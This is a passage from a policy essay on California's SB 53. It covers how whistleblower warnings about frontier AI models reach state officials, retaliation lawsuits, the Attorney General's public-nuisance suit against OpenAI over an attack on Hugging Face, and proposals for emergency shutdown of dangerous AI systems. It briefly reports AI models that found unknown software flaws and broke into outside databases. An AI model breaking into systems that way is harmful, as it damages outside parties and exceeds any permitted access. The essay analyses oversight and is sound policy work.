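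It is a good reason for careful reporting. The expert group sensibly thought that companies could safely publish general information about risks, but should disclose a specific vulnerability carefully, after telling the people able to fix it. A tester could likewise tell the Attorney General that a model had correctly answered 18 of 20 questions about making a nerve agent, and leave out the answers until he had a secure way to receive them.

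False alarms are a different problem, because even a confidential one uses up time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". Events have since weakened this complaint. By November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* could describe previously hypothetical risks as "serious, documented concerns", citing models that had found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. But a disaster with more than 50 casualties remains hypothetical, and officials with a small staff could easily spend a month on a false warning.

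A false alarm does the most damage in a newspaper, where it can ruin a product, so it makes sense to require stronger grounds from an employee who goes to the press than from one who goes to the government.

### What a retaliation case decides

Even a long series of whistleblower cases might not establish which AI models were dangerous. Suppose the nerve agent tester loses her job, sues and wins. The court has found that she had reasonable cause for her belief and that her report contributed to her dismissal. If chemists later show that the model's instructions would never have worked, the judgment is still correct.

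The tester might also lose even if the instructions work, because the company could prove that it would have fired her anyway for falsifying her expenses. The judge wouldn't order the company to withdraw the model in either case, since the lawsuit is about how the company treated her.

Such a case could have some value as a precedent. If a court found that a particular test result gave an engineer reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, other engineers with similar results could speak up more confidently, and a company might hesitate to call the result meaningless. But the court would have decided only that the engineer's fear was reasonable.

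Bonta's suit against OpenAI may come closer to defining the danger. He argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value, according to the International Business Times UK. To decide that, a court would have to consider how dangerous the testing was. It would probably also consider what OpenAI should have expected, since Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times. If he wins, other developers will have some guidance on how careful they must be when testing a model.

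Public nuisance is an old and very open standard, and the law behind it was not written for AI, so supporters of open standards may be right that cases can supply a meaning. However, the standard in Bonta's suit governs what companies do to the public, so the cases would define the danger directly. An employee's evidence could help Bonta prove such a case, but protecting the employee would not decide it.

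### What California officials can do with a warning

SB 53 gives the Attorney General few instructions about employees' warnings. He may pass them on to other officials, and his annual summary must cover the ones he has "reviewed". But the act does not require him to review any particular warning, investigate it or reply to the employee.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file after harm occurs, but no one is required to review an employee's warning beforehand.

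Employees may also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which the state originally set up for reports of lawbreaking. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the law requires him to refer calls to the appropriate government authority "for review and possible investigation". This works well for a factory worker who reports illegal dumping, because the state has environmental regulators. But no state agency has the job of deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, so it is unclear where he should refer a call from the tester with the nerve agent results.

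The Office of Emergency Services, the obvious candidate, can do little with her warning. LawAI finds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. SB 53 does not authorize it to inspect a developer, fine one or order changes to a model. Its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has categories for submitting critical safety incidents and companies' summaries of risks from internal use, but none for an employee's warning about something that has not happened yet. The Attorney General could forward her warning to the office, and the office could forward it to the legislature, but no one would have clear authority to tell the company to fix the model.

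Ganz and Koch are more hopeful. They believe the office can specify what companies must include in their risk assessments, and could use this power to make the companies themselves report the dangers they create. The text gives this reading little support. It requires the office to set up a way for developers to submit their summaries, but leaves the assessments to the developers and even lets them propose a different schedule.

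Local governments cannot easily fill the gap. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. For example, San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, could not require the company to test whether its models would help users with chemical weapons.

SB 53's own penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that breaches the act may go unpunished. If a developer with $400 million in yearly revenue hid an incident, an employee could safely report the violation, but the Attorney General would have to find another law that allowed a penalty.

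#### Using older powers

Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that he can act without a clear mandate from SB 53, but it does not show that he can act quickly. His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026, and sued in November, four months after the attack. An engineer who learns on Monday that her company will release a dangerous model on Tuesday needs someone who can act overnight. Bonta could ask a court for an urgent order, but he would have to persuade a judge within hours to block a product that might be worth billions of dollars. He would be relying on a legal theory that no court has yet ruled on in the OpenAI case, and his main evidence would be one employee's account.

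#### Understanding the warning

An official also has to know enough about AI to judge a report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch do not report how many people answered, and employees who distrust the government may be more likely to respond. Still, if many engineers feel this way, better protection alone may not persuade them to speak.

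Ganz and Koch think SB 53's most important effect could be to make California learn about AI. The Attorney General's office announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. An official who understands AI could at least tell an urgent warning from a confused one and explain the urgency to a judge or legislator.

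Outsiders will have trouble checking how well officials do this. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the incident reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services through records requests. Legislators and the governor may see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. Secrecy is clearly right for the details of a weapon, but it also means that few people will be able to notice if an official misunderstands a report.

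### Whether warnings lead to rules

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that weak powers are acceptable at first because the reports will help legislators write better laws. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. On this view, an employee's warning could be useful even if the official who received it could not help her at the time.

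California has begun to reconsider its law. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations from a new panel of experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards in place of the companies' own, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and could limit the use of AI to design its successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

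If legislators adopted all of this, an employee's warning would reach officials who had standards to apply and companies that had to meet them. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them.

The recommendations only partly support the idea that protected reports lead to rules. Newsom was responding to public cyberattacks and to the alarm that followed a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. Confidential reports may also have influenced him, but there is no public evidence that they did. The episode shows that governments revise their definitions after an incident, and a protected warning would be more valuable if it led them to act earlier.

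Another reply is that duties to disclose information give employees violations they can report to an official who does have a mandate. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the AI policy group ARI criticizes SB 53 for providing no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, which also shows how useful an employee can be.

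This is the stronger reply, because the Attorney General has clear power to act when a large developer breaks its framework. But it depends on the legislature having defined what a company must publish and obey. It therefore supports using whistleblower protection to enforce rules about the danger, not to replace them.

Independent auditors could eventually take over some of this checking. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws on organizations that verify AI safety. But Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, and the panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to developers. Auditors may also need the same protection as employees because, as Ganz and Koch point out, a confidentiality agreement can stop outside evaluators from telling a regulator that a company has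 ignored their findings.

The panel's most powerful proposal would let state officials order an emergency shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous if its developer refuses to contain it. An engineer's warning could then stop a model the same day. Officials who shut down a product with millions of users would soon have to defend the order in court, so legislators would need to give them a workable test of danger. The definition in SB 53 may be too demanding for that purpose, since the break-in at Hugging Face, which did much to prompt the proposal, might not have met it.
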